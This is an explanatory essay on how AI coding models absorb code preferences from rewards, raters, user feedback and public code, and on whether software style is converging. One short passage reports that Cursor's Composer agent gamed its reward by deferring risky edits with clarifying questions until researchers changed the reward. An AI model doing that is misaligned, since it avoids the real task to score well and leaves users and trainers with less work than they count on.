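| `total = total * 0.8` | Wrong, since it takes off 20% | 0.95 |

The wrong line scores higher than the correct line written in a different notation. The gap would be smaller in a full patch, since each line is a small part of the text. But a model that solved the problem in four functions would still score lower than one that copied the author's single function, even if both solutions worked.

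This reward doesn't require running the code, which is expensive and often impractical for real projects. Wei and colleagues used it to train a version of Meta's Llama 3 to fix bugs, and the model solved 41.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at the time the best result for a model of its size. Across so many patches, one author's quirks probably have little effect on what the model learns. Habits shared by contributors to public GitHub projects would remain, because they all push the reward in the same direction.

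The people who write instructions for paid raters also influence which preferences a model learns. For the code in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of comparisons, raters from Scale AI had to assess whether each answer had enough comments and followed established coding styles. The engineers in Mokhova and colleagues' study disagreed most about commenting. A reward model trained on these comparisons may learn to favor comments mainly because raters were instructed to look for them.

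A coding product can collect its users' opinions without asking for them. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, predicts the user's next edit more than 400 million times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training the model behind these predictions on which suggestions users accept or reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' reactions to Cursor's coding agent into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In one test, this made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the program and dissatisfied replies from users 3.13% less likely.

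Data on this scale make chance errors tiny, but someone who makes 500 requests a day has fifty times the influence of someone who makes ten, unless the trainers correct for this. Rewards based on users' reactions also leave loopholes. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

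How often someone accepts suggestions may reflect the person more than the code. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and built a model that predicts, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. The model was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. The improvement they report implies that a general coding model got about 49% on the same task, no better than guessing.

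Two of the most important predictors were the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted and the version of the editor. The editor version tended to change with the underlying AI model, so it may partly reflect the quality of the suggestions. But a developer's acceptance rate mostly measures how readily they accept suggestions, which is closer to severity than to taste. Trainers could remove this effect by comparing suggestions that the same developer accepted and rejected.

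AI companies also have their own ideas about good code. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an interview about codex-1, OpenAI researcher Hanson Wang says much of the training effort went into matching "the taste or the preferences of professional software engineers". His colleague Alexander Embiricos compares this training to a talented graduate's first three years in a job. Graduates who spend those years at different companies learn different habits. Anthropic wrote its own taste into *Frontend Design*, an add-on that steers Claude towards asymmetry and unexpected combinations of typefaces, and away from generic fonts, predictable purple gradients and standard components, though a bank's designers might prefer the standard components.

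### How far these groups differ

Who supplied the judgments matters partly because these groups don't all want the same thing. For example, as noted earlier, AI judges and users give different weight to clear names and long explanations.

The quality of public code also varies by place, even within one country. In *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality*, Zolduoarrati, Licorish and Stanger (2026) checked code in Stack Overflow answers by Americans, in five programming languages, for breaches of coding rules. Code from technology centres such as California had moderate numbers of reliability and readability problems, while code from Maine, which has little technology industry, had fewer reliability and performance problems. Code from regions with higher incomes and more evenly distributed wealth tended to be better.

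The differences between California and Maine may reflect the experience of the people who post answers in each state, or the kinds of questions they answer, rather than their tastes. The most common breaches were of readability rules, largely about spacing, and many developers would not notice them. Still, the study suggests that a model trained by imitation learns different habits depending on whose code it sees. The study covers only the United States, and differences between countries could be larger.

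Disagreement is common among paid raters too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 pairs of AI answers with four raters for each pair. On 39% of the pairs, raters chose different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. The collection covers AI answers in general, so the figure for code alone could differ.

### Models' own habits

Whatever mix of developer judgments a model learns reaches its users as defaults, and those defaults affect a lot of software. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 22% to 29% of the GitHub projects it studied were using coding agents by February 2026.

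*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested the default choices of eight models, all of them now old. It gave them 525 Python tasks without naming a library, the ready-made code that programmers build on. All eight models used the same three libraries most often, led by the numerical library NumPy. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. For new projects that needed high speed, such as a trading platform, the models chose Python in 58% of cases and never chose Rust, a faster language.

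Twist and colleagues also take the models' use of only 32 to 39 libraries each as a sign of low diversity. This is less convincing because the reference solutions used 34. The instructions also required the models to use an outside library, which could have encouraged unnecessary ones, although the models' favourite libraries stayed much the same when the researchers changed the wording.

Default choices can change quickly from one model to the next. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports tests of Anthropic's coding tool on four small projects, using requests that named no product, such as "add caching" (storing recent results so the program needn't fetch them again). Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while the 2026 model Fable 5 wrote one in 57% of its answers. Across all 20 kinds of request, the share of custom code rose from 11% to 21%. Developers who leave this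 choice to the model get the new default as soon as they switch models, whether or not developers' preferences in general have changed.

Amplifying sells its research to companies that want models to recommend their products, but its results don't suggest that the models' choices are fixed. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data end in the same month, agreed on whether to write custom code 95% of the time and on the exact tool 80% of the time. The top choice also changed with the type of project in 13 of the 20 categories. In another test, Amplifying (2026) asked Kimi, GLM and Claude the same questions in English and Chinese and got different choices.

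### Whether people's code is becoming more alike

If developers keep the code a model writes, its habits should show up in finished software, and names are the clearest case. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, measured 27 features of the names in GitHub projects, such as their length and whether they join words with underscores. The average difference in these features between two new Python projects fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. In the other five languages in the study, the most recent projects were also more alike than earlier ones, though the timing varied.

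Projects whose change histories mentioned AI tools used longer names. In Python, their function names averaged 16.0 characters, compared with 13.7 in other projects. They also more often followed each language's usual way of joining words in names. *code_transformed* (2025) found that single-letter names and names ending in digits were becoming rarer in Python, and both are also rarer in AI-written code. Neither study can prove that AI caused the change, because developers also copy one another, and automatic style checks may have become more common.

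In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 public entries to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. One measure compared the literal text of entries to the same contest, and the other compared their approaches, using a language model's representation of what the code was meant to do. The text became more alike after the release of ChatGPT, by roughly 9% if we extend the fitted trend to mid-2026, but the approaches showed no clear change.

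The most striking example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, and by May 2026, 91.9% of the Kaggle entries that set a seed used it. Names and routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts also converged, but calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. Burtch attributes this difference to contestants choosing the algorithm themselves and leaving the rest to the assistant.

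This fits the pattern well, but the finding about approaches is less certain than it sounds. The margin of error on its trend includes a decline as fast as the one in wording, and contests with a higher share of apparently AI-written entries also had slightly more similar approaches. Kaggle contestants also have a strong reason to differ from each other because they are competing, whereas a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug, and doesn't care how, leaves both the wording and the approach to the model.

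The results differ for older projects. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2021, 2024 and 2026 versions of 50 long-lived projects, all of which had adopted coding agents by 2026. Functions within the Java projects became less alike, and those within the Python projects showed no significant change. This is consistent with the studies of names, because the paper compared functions within a project, while Tamura and Tsugawa compared new projects with each other. Most of the code in an old project may also predate the agents.

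If developers eventually learn what good code looks like by reading the output of a few models, they will probably agree more often when researchers or companies ask them to rate code. That increased agreement wouldn't show that their standard makes code easier to change. A company that trained its next model on their ratings would reproduce some of its last model's habits, and the increased agreement would make those habits appear to have stronger human support.

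### Keeping more than one standard

The simplest way to respect differences between projects is to tell the model about them. Many projects now keep an AGENTS.md file that sets out their conventions for coding agents. A large project can have several, and The Decoder reports that when two conflict, OpenAI's Codex follows the one deepest in the folder structure. The payments team could require code like version A in its own folder while the rest of the company follows version B. Embiricos told VentureBeat that OpenAI also trained the model to infer a project's style from its existing code.

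This moves the disagreement to the team, which has to settle it or let whoever writes the file decide, and someone has to keep the file up to date. Inferring style from existing code takes less work, but old code contains mistakes as well as conventions, and a new project has no code to learn from. The model's defaults therefore have the most influence at the start of a project, when developers choose languages and structures that are hard to change later.

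Companies could instead adapt the model to each team. Some habits are local. Tamura and Tsugawa found that in five of the six languages, names were more alike in projects whose owners were closer in GitHub's network of collaborators, even as names in general converged. Cursor's developers are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. The earlier attempt to predict individual readability ratings failed, but it had only three examples from each student, while a working team gives feedback all day.

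The amount of feedback needed depends on how strong the team's preference is. If its members choose smaller functions 80% of the time, about 20 choices would usually be enough to distinguish that preference from an even split. If they choose them 60% of the time, it takes about 190. These figures assume the answers differ only in function size, but in everyday work most pairs differ in many ways at once. Adapting a model to a team also makes the team's habits harder to change. If a team writes overlong functions and accepts more of them from the model, the model would learn to keep writing them.

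Siththaranjan and colleagues propose keeping the disagreement inside the reward model. Their method gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, described by an average μ and a spread σ. The predicted choice then becomes

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given value. A design that some developers love and others hate gets a large σ, while one that everybody finds acceptable gets a small one.

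They tested the idea on chatbot answers that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. The drop showed that the mixed data contained conflicting standards. With a related version, which lets the distribution of scores take any shape, they could also rank answers cautiously, by the low end of each answer's range of scores instead of the average. This cut the share of cases in which the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one from 32% to 13%, and the model judged helpfulness just as accurately.

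For code, the same rule would favour designs that few developers strongly dislike, probably including design B in the example above. That is a sensible default for a stranger's project, but it could rule out an unusual design that suits the project best. The range also reflects noise, not only taste. Evidence that developers disagree doesn't show which version a particular developer wants. The model could ask or write both versions, but either would take some of the time the developer hoped to save.

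The opposite approach is to train only on examples where raters agree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five ratings for each pair of answers, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which used about 1,000 raters in the United States, handled disagreement similarly. It acknowledges that raters can disagree because their preferences differ, not only because they misunderstood the task.

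Filtering removes careless ratings, but it can also create agreement where there was none. If five people choose between two answers, at least three of them must choose the same one. Keeping the three that agree most would always produce a unanimous panel, even if all five chose at random. If 80% of developers prefer version A, a panel of five filtered this way would favour version A 94% of the time, with no dissent on record. The two datasets used finer scales, which makes the effect weaker, but the filtering still favours majorities.

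Dropping the disputed pairs has another drawback. The reward model learns nothing from them, but the coding model still has to produce version A or B whenever someone asks for an invoice function. It will follow whatever pattern it learned elsewhere, perhaps from public code, without guidance from any rater.

### The case for one default

Many developers would accept a single style even if it weren't their own. Someone who moves between projects reads code faster when names and layouts follow the same pattern, and Tamura and Tsugawa say convergence may make coordination easier. OpenStack's reviewers already let automatic checks settle formatting before they vote. Familiar libraries help in similar ways, since more people know how to use them and they tend to work well together. A predictable model is also easier to supervise than one that changes its style with each user.

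There is no sign so far that more AI involvement has made established projects messier. Marchezan and colleagues' 50 projects had significantly fewer code smells relative to the amount of code in 2026, although complexity, bugs and security problems showed no consistent change. The study had no comparison group of projects without agents, and the smell counts came from SonarQube, whose results only partly match experts' judgments.

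The argument is strongest when developers are nearly indifferent. For example, it makes little difference to anyone whether a program's random seed is 42 or 7. The argument also has some force when developers have firm preferences but the stakes are small, because those who dislike the default may lose less than everyone gains from consistency. A team that feels strongly can still override the default in an AGENTS.md file.

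The case for a shared default is weakest where the right choice depends on the project. Developers who know that a trading platform has to respond within microseconds would be unlikely to choose Python for consistency, but the older models often did. A shared default also spreads its mistakes. If thousands of teams accept the same flawed login code because each found it reasonable, one attack may work against all of them, and a reviewer who sees only one program cannot tell that the others have the same flaw.
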